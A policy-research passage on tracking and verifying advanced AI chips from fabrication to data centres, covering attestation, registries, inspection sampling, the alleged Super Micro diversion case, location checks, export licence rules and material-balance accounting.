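Each Nvidia card has a sticker with a serial number and a barcode (NVIDIA, 2023). The serial number belongs to the board, and several GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU also has its own identifier, the UUID, which software can read but which does not match any physical label, according to Nvidia's documentation. An inspector with a barcode scanner would only be checking stickers, which someone could copy or move to another card. At final test, the chip has no board serial number because it is not on a board yet.

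A manufacturer can permanently write a number into the die itself by burning tiny fuses. IEEE's *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2023) describes two kinds of die identifier: the production lot with the die's position on its wafer, or a unique number fused on each die. The first kind is especially useful to a monitor because it links a finished chip to its position on a wafer map. But anyone who can read a chip's number can copy it, so a counterfeit chip or altered software could report the number of a registered chip.

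A cryptographic key solves this problem, because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied how this works on Nvidia's H100. During manufacture, each chip gets a unique Device Identity Key in its fuses, which only one security processor inside the chip can read. A check has three steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
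2. The chip returns a report on its firmware and settings that includes the number, signed with a key that depends on the identities built into the silicon.
3. The inspector verifies the signature and the chain of certificates behind it, which leads back to Nvidia.

A recording of an earlier answer would fail because the random number would be wrong. But the method depends on Nvidia, which could issue certificates for chips it never declared. Gu and colleagues also do not analyze sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its connections. These attacks are difficult and often destroy the chip, but a government might accept losing a few chips to learn how to copy a key.

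The third kind of identity is a fingerprint based on small, random manufacturing differences between dies. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern on an RTX 5090 gaming card barely changed over six hours at full load and differed clearly from that of an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card.

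Those are two different products, though, and a registry would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research to argue that it is possible. Their method may be more useful for checking a chip's model than for identifying individual chips. On a B200, for example, signals took 30 clock cycles longer to cross between the two dies, a delay that a single-die chip would not show in the same form.

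Nvidia's main data centre chips therefore have the strongest of these identities. The company introduced signed reports with the H100 generation, and Blackwell chips provide them too, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Consumer cards such as the RTX 5090 do not provide them. Software can measure fingerprints without extra hardware, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that circuits designed to produce secure fingerprints still need research. A registry that also covered chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei would have to establish what each company's chips can prove.

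### Opening the register at final test

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry that tracks each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction. It would need reports from at least Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Ansari rates such a registry as achievable in the near term, requiring engineering work but no fundamental research.

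Final test is a good place to create the entry because it is the first time that a complete chip is running. Shavit's directory would have added a chip's identity only when it reached its final owner, which would leave out finished chips in a warehouse. The procedure could be:

1. At wafer test, the test company records the number and result of each die.
2. The packager records which dies and memory stacks go into each package.
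3. At final test, the test company checks the chip's signature. It then enters the chip's public key, die numbers, model and grade in the register, with itself as the first holder.
4. The board maker later adds the board's serial number, so that inspectors at a data centre can scan the label and ask a sample of chips for signatures.

Belfield's six companies do not include KYEC or any other independent test company, so the third step would require a longer list. It would also require supervising the place where the keys go into the fuses. If a plant could put the same key into two chips, it could register one and sell the other, and inspectors would notice only if they found both.

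### Locks against extra copies

Hardware security researchers have worked since the 2000s on the similar problem of how a designer can stop a contract plant from making more chips than the designer ordered. *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) proposed a lock that keeps each chip from working until the designer approves it.

A chip's control logic moves through a set of states and works normally only after it reaches one particular starting state. The designer adds many extra states, and a small circuit that depends on manufacturing variation makes each chip power up in a different one.

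1. The designer sends the plant the layout but keeps the map of how the states connect.
2. The plant makes the chips, which are all locked.
3. It reads the power-up state of each chip and sends it to the designer.
4. The designer works out which inputs lead from there to the normal starting state, and returns them as the key for that chip.

k bits give 2ᵏ states. If the original design used m of them, a chip powers up unlocked with probability m/2ᵏ, which is less than one in ten million for m = 100 and k = 30.

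Two chips may power up in the same state, and then one key could unlock both. Among d chips with k added bits, the expected number of matching pairs is about d²/2ᵏ⁺¹. A million chips with 30 added bits would have about 466 such pairs. To keep the chance of any match below one in a million among today's roughly 20 million AI chips, k must be at least 68. Alkabani and Koushanfar tested only 12, 15 and 18 added bits, so their experiments show that the circuits add little overhead but not that the method works at this scale. *Provably Secure Active IC Metering Techniques for Piracy Avoidance* (Koushanfar, 2012) later added formal security proofs.

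Rahman and colleagues identified a more practical flaw. The plant has to unlock the chips before it can test them, so it can claim a low yield and ask for more keys. The designer knows how many keys it has sent but not how many working chips the plant has.

Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, dealt with this by taking the decision about which chips pass away from the plant. Rahman and colleagues set out the steps:

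1. Each chip generates a random number, which the plant sends to the designer.
2. The designer changes the number in secret, encrypts it and returns it as a test key.
3. The chip decrypts the key and uses the result to scramble its test output.
4. The plant runs the test and sends back the scrambled output, which only the designer can interpret.
5. The designer decides whether the die passes, and the packager repeats the process after packaging.
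6. If the chip passes again, the designer sends the key that unlocks it.

A plant can no longer pretend that good chips are bad, because it does not know the correct answers. But it has to wait for the designer at every die, which would be very slow on a busy line. The 2014 version by Rahman and colleagues lets the plant send the results for many chips at once. It also scrambles the output differently after packaging, so the packager cannot submit the fab's old results instead of testing the chips.

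Both methods rely on the uncertain assumption that the plant cannot remove the lock or work out the key, even though it has the complete layout. Plaza and Markov (2014) demonstrated a simple attack on chip locking and proposed a different lock that allows testing before activation.

Neither method works if the designer is the suspect. Alkabani and Koushanfar considered foundries and foreign governments the most likely adversaries and gave the designer all the keys. In the Sophgo case, the customer had ordered every die, so it would have unlocked all 2.9 million. A government that controlled both the designer and the plant could leave the lock out of the design.

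A monitoring body could issue a second key that each chip would need to work, and supply only as many of these keys as the designer had declared chips. The body would then need to examine the layout for ways around the lock. It could also stop any company's production, a power that governments might refuse to give it. Aarne and Petrie suggest a possible compromise for security processors, in which each of two rival blocs supplies one and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ.

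### Sampling chips for required features

An agreement might require new AI chips to have security features, such as a way to verify their location. Aarne and Petrie describe how to check a more ambitious feature, a "guarantee processor" that reports on or restricts what the AI chip does. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and the chips would be assigned to test facilities at random. Inspectors would then examine about one in 1,000 finished devices more closely. They would try unusual inputs, tamper with the device to see whether it disabled itself, and take detailed images of some chips to compare with the design.

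If inspectors sample a share p of all chips and n chips have been altered, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Altered chips | Sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore more reliable for finding a large batch of altered chips than a small one. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of 16 altered chips, inspectors would have to examine about 17 percent of production, which is impractical if the examination destroys the chip. The table also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, the chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips at the lower sampling rate would fall from 63 percent to 39 percent.

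Checking whether a chip matches its design is difficult because an H100 has 80 billion transistors under many layers of metal. Even a perfect match would not show that the design is secure, since it could have had a weakness from the start. Aarne and Petrie would want an international review of the design, or a new design that rival countries develop together.

Nvidia's existing security system would be hard for outsiders to review. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of its structure by intercepting communications between Nvidia's software and the chip. They could not be certain which of two internal processors produces the signed reports, because Nvidia's public descriptions are inconsistent.

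A chip can also have a feature that is switched off. The H100's confidential computing mode, which protects data while the chip is using it, depends on a setting that the operator can change before a reset. Testing a sample of chips at the factory would show that they support the mode, but inspectors would need signed reports from the data centre to know whether it was on.

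## Server assembly and delivery to data centres

A register that starts at final test would record who holds each chip, but usually not who will operate it. The operator's name tends to appear for the first time in an order for servers.

### From chip to customer

An AI chip needs power, cooling, network connections and an ordinary processor to send it work. In the most common design, eight Nvidia chips sit on one large board, and a server builder installs the board in a metal case with the other components. The finished server often weighs more than 100 kilograms. In Nvidia's newer rack-scale design, 18 trays of four chips share a rack, and switches in the same rack let all 72 chips work as one machine.

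The sales routes are more complicated than the assembly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and the rest buy through resellers. A few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply the resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered around the world. The company whose brand is on a server may not have assembled it, because contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build servers for other companies.

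Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, but they are not allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but American officials would usually need another government's help to see the resellers' records.

For a monitor, this stage adds four things:

- The order names a customer, often the first company in the chain that claims it will run the chips.
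- The delivery address is a place that an inspector can visit.
- A server is much harder to carry off unnoticed than a chip that fits in one hand.
- The builder can record which chips are in which server. An inspector could later switch the server on and check that the same chips are still inside.

### Whether racks are easier to track

A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers but only about 13,900 rack-scale systems. Each rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so few buildings can run one. A working rack also connects all its chips through the same switches, and an inspector could ask for a signed response from every chip in one session.

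However, the trays slide out, so counting racks would not reveal missing trays. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that each B200, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A tray of four similar chips would therefore equal about 10 H100s, and two missing trays would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents at which the MIRI draft requires monitoring.

Stored racks are also difficult to test. An inspector could test an air-cooled server at a warehouse with a suitable power supply, but a liquid-cooled rack has to be tested at a data centre. Rack-scale systems are easier to track once they are running, but possibly harder to track before that. They also wouldn't make it easier to track eight-chip servers, which are still sold and are the kind that smugglers have mostly handled.

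### How many chips go missing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists have described as diverted or missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are very wide. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent in its central case, partly because investigators detect about that share of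 tax evasion.

The Super Micro case and the smaller Megaspeed case make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found servers and racks containing about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 could include chips in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

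Smaller cases involve similar methods. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors in Houston allege that Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse and the goods relabelled with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low.

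### The Super Micro case

The allegations come from an indictment that prosecutors in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026. It charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Each faced separate counts of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme:

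1. A company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.
2. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
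4. The defendants staged thousands of replicas that did not work in warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real servers.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data centre space. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were replicas.

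The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

Electricity records would have been harder to fake than stickers. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. At 10 to 14 kilowatts each, these servers would need 100 to 140 megawatts, not counting cooling. An auditor could have asked the local utility whether Company-1 had that much power.

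The outcomes so far are more limited than the allegations:

- Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). EconoTimes gives 3 May 2027 as the next court date.
- Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported. The plea covers four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes gives a sentencing date of 8 September 2027.
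- Chang was still at large at the beginning of December 2026.
- Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out in Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish Liaw's or Chang's guilt.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new version of the indictment on 8 December 2026. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors accuse an executive of a Chinese electronics business, acting for Megaspeed, of plotting with others to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes this as an expansion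 of the Super Micro case. In April, Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. If their purchases overlap, Epoch AI's total of alleged diversions counts some chips twice.

### What trade statistics can show

Trade statistics can help investigators look for diversion before anyone is indicted. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The machines may have been for data centres in Malaysia, or some may have gone on to China. Investigators could check for shipments to China by comparing the servers that China records as imports from Malaysia with those that Malaysia records as exports to China.

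Smuggling could make China's import figure higher than Malaysia's export figure. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has good reason to describe them as something else or name another destination.

A gap could have other causes, though:

- China records imports by country of origin, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a trader in Singapore or Hong Kong buys a Malaysian server and sells it to China, only China's figures will show a shipment from Malaysia to China. Malaysia does make servers: Super Micro's plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce.
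- Customs categories do not separate AI servers from other computers, so many of the machines could be ordinary servers. Others could contain chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China at the time, such as the H20 before April 2025.
- The two countries may classify the same equipment differently, for instance as servers in one and computer parts in the other.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance. This normally adds a few percent, so it could explain only a small gap.

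A gap would therefore justify an investigation, but it would not reliably show how much smuggling had occurred. The average value per machine would help distinguish between the explanations, because an eight-chip AI server costs around $250,000, based on figures in the Super Micro case, and most ordinary servers cost far less.

### Checks after the sale

Avellar and Grunewald rate methods that governments could introduce within about a year. Six of them check where chips are:

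| Method | Rated effectiveness | Current use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Site inspections | High | Established | Invasive |
| Inspections by fixed video camera | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive during setup |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
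| Random return requests | High | New | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks from response times | High | New | Not invasive |

The two new methods have no record in export enforcement, so their high ratings are predictions.

**Document tracing** means following a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald would limit it mainly to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, because following every resale is impractical. Tracing would catch careless exporters, but it probably would not have caught Company-1, whose paperwork allegedly named a real buyer at a real address.

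**Site inspections** deserve their high rating only if inspectors test the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining stickers for tampering, checking the identities of company representatives and confirming that servers work. For stronger confirmation, they suggest asking a running chip for a signed response. After the Super Micro case, the signed response should be the main test, and inspectors should use serial numbers only to choose which servers to test. Testing one server would be enough if all 2,107 in a warehouse were replicas, but if only 5 percent were, inspectors would need to test about 60 for a 95 percent chance of finding a replica.

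**Video** costs less than a visit, but a camera can't distinguish a real server from a replica with the right sticker. Avellar and Grunewald also worry that AI could generate a fake live feed. Their safeguards include giving staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack, and using cameras that sign their own footage. Unlike scheduled tours, fixed cameras also record what happens before the inspector arrives, which is when the incriminating footage in the Super Micro case was filmed.

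**Random return requests** give an owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring the chip back from another country in time. If 37 percent of a company's chips were missing, the highest estimate that could be drawn from the Megaspeed figures, ten requests would include a missing chip 99 percent of the time. If 1 percent were missing, the chance would be 10 percent.

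The disruption should be small for chips that slot into a board. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, operators already replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. Owners of rack-scale systems would probably have to return a larger part of a tray. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a relabelled chip.

**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a signed request from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the maximum distance is

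distance ≤ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometres, well short of the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. This test is less decisive close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about a millisecond for the test to show that it was still in Vietnam.

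An owner can delay the chip's reply to the reference server, which makes the chip's location uncertain. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that unusually fast connections could make a chip look closer than it is. This would work against a system that assumes normal internet speeds, but not against one that uses the physical limit on signal speed. More serious attacks would include taking control of the reference server or copying the chip's key.

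The cost of location verification is low, at under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the reference servers. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on exported AI chips. The main limitation is that a chip can respond only when it is running and online, so the method cannot show whether a server still in its crate is in Johor or Shenzhen.

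Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine the methods, checking locations continuously and using video and site visits when something looks wrong. This would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose that independent auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work. No such system exists yet. BIS would need to assign the auditors itself, because a company that chose its own could look for a lenient one.

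### The November 2026 licence rules

Until late 2026, a server builder could generally ship AI servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received no application naming the end user. BIS changed this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to this list.

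Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS should therefore get some record of both kinds of sale. However, these records cover shipments and do not show what is in a building today, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the rules for one group of approved data centres, which must already keep logs and report twice a year.

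The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Inspectors enforcing this limit would need to know who is renting the chips, and they could not learn this from serial numbers or location checks.

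Other changes in 2026 loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) records that in January BIS began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, with independent testing in the United States as one condition. In July, it approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without a licence. Front companies may now look for countries outside the group of five, so BIS would need to watch for sudden growth in orders from those countries.

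### Why these checks need a list of chips

An inspector at a fab or packaging plant could not have found the alleged replicas, because Super Micro's suppliers had made and delivered the real chips as ordered. Checks on servers are the only ones that deal directly with diversion after a sale. They can reveal a buyer with no data centre, a chip that has stopped responding or a rack with missing trays.

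But these checks all require a list of chips. Auditors use it to choose which serial numbers to trace or request, and a location check can reveal that a chip isn't responding only if the chip is on the register. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. If server builders supplied the entries, the registry would omit any chips they didn't report.

Suppose a builder receives 8,000 B200s, enough for 1,000 servers, and reports 990. All 990 could pass inspection while the other ten, equivalent to about 200 H100s, went to an unauthorised buyer. A list of chips from final test would show that the builder had received 80 more than it had reported using. The list would matter even more if the authorities did not know about the builder, which is possible because a small workshop can fit finished boards into cases without the rare equipment a fab needs.

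## Comparing counts between stages

In the server builder example, comparing the number of chips delivered with the number used reveals the 80 unreported chips. Nuclear plant inspectors rely on the same kind of comparison, which they call a material balance.

### The material balance

The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a formula that amounts to

unaccounted-for amount = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

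The first three terms give the stock a site should have according to its records, and the last is the stock people count there. If a warehouse starts the month with 5,000 AI chips, receives 20,000 and ships 18,000, it should have 7,000 left. If inspectors find 6,900, 100 are missing. Anything the site destroys counts as a shipment.

What a discrepancy means depends on whether the goods are items or bulk material. Nuclear fuel assemblies are items that inspectors can count, so there should be no discrepancy. Uranium powder is bulk material, which a plant has to weigh and analyse. Every measurement has an error and some powder stays in the equipment, so there is nearly always a discrepancy, even if nobody has diverted any powder. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

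*Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a plant should respond to a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is above a warning level, the plant has to investigate and document the cause. A discrepancy of at least three standard errors is significant, and if the plant cannot explain it, it normally has to take a new inventory. If a major discrepancy remains unexplained, the plant has to shut down completely and clean out its equipment. The NRC also warns that a discrepancy within the expected error, or even one of exactly zero, does not rule out theft.

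The IAEA can add up the results of successive periods to catch small, repeated thefts. Random errors of 1,000 units a month add up to about 3,500 over a year because they partly cancel out, while thefts of 1,000 a month add up to 12,000.

Dies, HBM stacks and packaged chips can be counted individually, so the counts at a warehouse that stores them should balance exactly. Counts at a fab or packaging plant are harder to balance because many of the items that go in never come out as products. If monitors estimate those losses from a typical yield, they introduce an error similar to the one from weighing powder, but usually larger. The error repeats every month, so adding up the results doesn't cancel it out.

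### From 10,000 wafers to 199,500 chips

The following case is invented, but the quantities are realistic.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 60 on each of 10,000 wafers | 600,000 |
| Good dies | 70% yield | 420,000 |
| Packages started | 2 dies each | 210,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 8 per package | 1,680,000 |
| Finished chips | 95% packaging yield | 199,500 |

If a wafer holds 60 candidate dies, each die is about 820 square millimetres, close to the largest that a fab can print. Each Blackwell chip has two dies and eight memory stacks. In 2025, the four big American chip designers used about 1,000 advanced wafers a day.

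If the fab reports a yield of 67 percent instead of the true 70 percent, it can record 18,000 good dies as scrap and keep them. Those dies are enough to start 9,000 packages and finish 8,550 chips. If each chip were as powerful as a B200, together they would equal about 21,000 H100s.

Chance alone would not produce a difference of that size. If each die failed independently, the number of good dies would typically vary by about 350, the square root of 600,000 × 0.7 × 0.3. But the inspector doesn't know the true average yield, which depends on the design and on how well the fab has mastered the process. Even if the inspector could estimate that yield with a standard error of one percentage point, the expected number of good dies would have a standard error of 6,000. Under the NRC's rule of three standard errors, the missing 18,000 dies would only just count as significant.

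The memory count is a much better check. The 9,000 hidden packages need 72,000 stacks. At the false yield, there would be enough good dies for 201,000 packages, which would use 1,608,000 stacks. If the memory makers' records show 1,680,000 delivered and the packaging plant has no stacks left over, the excess is about 4.5 percent. That is well above the 1 percent difference that exporters must investigate under the American exception for older HBM.

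A cheat could instead try to buy the extra memory on the black market. It would cost $288 million at the $4,000 per stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026.

### Accounting for scrap

The 10,500 packages that fail in this example contain 21,000 dies and 84,000 HBM stacks. Epoch AI assumes that plants discard the dies and memory in failed packages. That assumption is reasonable for estimating commercial production, but a monitor would need evidence that the plants had discarded them.

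The failed packages contain 84,000 stacks, and the hidden dies need only 72,000. If a cheat could recover 86 percent of the stacks in working order, the memory makers' records would no longer reveal the fraud. AI Frontiers reports that the Taiwanese companies that sent HBM to China with simple processors had attached it loosely so that buyers could remove it. Recovering stacks from a normal CoWoS package would be much harder because resin fills the gaps around the connections. A cheat might find it easier to build fake failed packages from rejected dies and defective stacks, then keep an equal number of good dies and stacks.

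Lying about the packaging yield would be simpler still. If the packager reports 92 percent instead of 95, it can hide 6,300 working chips. Understating die yield by the same amount would hide 8,550 chips, but those would still need memory. The 6,300 chips hidden at packaging already contain their dies and memory, so the packager's records would match the suppliers'. Detecting the lie would require examining the chips reported as failures.

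Waste is a weak point in nuclear accounting too. The IAEA expects an error of 4 percent for separate scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores, compared with 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication. Chip plants could do much better if they kept their rejects whole, because inspectors could then count them, whereas crushed rejects can only be weighed.

### Delays and stockpiles

The example follows a single batch from start to finish. In a working plant, the dies that arrive this month go into different chips from the ones that leave this month, because packaging and testing take about eight weeks. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew quickly during 2025. If a plant's output doubles in a year, it starts about 11 percent more packages each week than it did eight weeks earlier. Comparing this week's starts with this week's finished chips would therefore make about a tenth of the chips appear to be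 missing, even if none had failed.

Monitors could avoid this error by including unfinished packages in the closing stock or by following numbered batches through the plant. Epoch AI cannot see inside the plants, so it uses fixed proportions. It assigns two-thirds of the memory and packaging for each quarter's chips to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter. For logic wafers, it assigns 77 percent to the previous quarter and 23 percent to the same quarter.

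Goods in transit between two plants are in neither plant's stock. The IAEA matches each shipment with a receipt and informs governments of the results twice a year. That would be too slow for chips, which can go from completed wafer to sale in ten weeks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests requiring data centres and warehouses to hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Otherwise, an operator could always claim that the chips an inspector wanted to see had just left.

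Stockpiles can also create a gap between what a company buys and what it sells. AMD's stock of finished goods doubled in 2025 from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, according to Epoch AI, while its unfinished goods rose by only 11 percent. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million Ascend 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips, which would use fewer than 1.5 million dies, because it did not have enough memory for more. An estimate of Huawei's output based on SMIC's dies would have been more than 50 percent too high.

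Published estimates are detailed enough for a rough balance of Huawei's foreign memory. The calculation below counts eight memory stacks for each 910C and four for each 910B. It assumes that between half and all of the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, and that every 2025 chip that was not a 910C was a 910B.

| Entry | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Obtained from abroad, according to Patel and colleagues | 13 million |
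| In chips shipped in 2024 | 2.0–3.0 million |
| In chips shipped in 2025 | 5.8 million |
| Left for 2026, according to Epoch AI | 3.4 million |
| Unaccounted for | 0.7–1.7 million |

The entry for 2026 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the remaining stockpile, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could supply another 430,000 910Cs.

Packaging failures could explain the whole discrepancy if 7 to 18 percent of packages failed. Other Chinese companies' use of the memory could also explain it. At the 70 percent yield that AI Frontiers assumes for 2026, Huawei would have needed more than 14 million stacks, which does not fit these figures. Huawei's packaging yield was therefore probably higher, or it received more foreign memory than Patel and colleagues counted.

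The balance suggests that the estimates are broadly compatible, even though they come from different analysts. However, it could easily miss a million stacks, enough for 125,000 910Cs.

### Which stages reveal which violations

The table covers a typical case of each violation: a hidden fab, a known fab that under-reports its output, diversion of finished chips, and an AI chip that its maker describes as something else.

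| Violation | Logic fab | HBM plant | Packaging | Testing | Server assembly and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden plant | No | Yes, if its chips use declared memory | Yes, if a declared packager receives its dies | Yes, if a declared company tests its chips | Yes, if its chips reach a declared builder |
| Under-reported output | Only if inspectors check the rejects | Yes, if stack deliveries exceed what the reported dies need | Yes, if the packager counts the dies it receives | Yes, if there are more chips than the reported dies allow | Only if unregistered chips turn up |
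| Diversion | No | No | No | No, but it provides the list of chips | Yes, if inspectors test the chips |
| Misdescribed chip | Yes from the design file, no from a wafer count | Sometimes, if the order doesn't suit the stated product | Usually, from the dies and stacks | Yes, from measured performance | Yes from a signed report, no from a label |

Inspectors at declared plants can detect a hidden plant only through its dealings with those plants. If a hidden fab sends dies to a declared packager, the packager will have more dies than declared fabs shipped to it. A hidden packaging plant that uses dies and memory stacks from declared makers creates a shortage, because those parts never appear in a registered chip. If a country hid every stage and made its own memory, the counts at declared plants would show no discrepancy.

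Diversion can also happen earlier, in which case the next stage's records can reveal it. TSMC's own accounts for Sophgo would have balanced. But if every packager had reported the dies it received, nearly 3 million Sophgo dies would have been missing from their records, unless a declared packager had processed them.

Even a perfect HBM balance would miss about half of the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, including 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR in phones.

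Baker also considers two violations that do not fit neatly into the table. First, a declared fab could have secret chipmaking machines. Its purchases could expose it, for example if it buys 11,000 blank wafers but accounts for only 10,000. Second, a facility could keep chips that it claims to have destroyed. Counts at later stages would not reveal this, because nobody expects to see those chips again, so someone has to watch the destruction.

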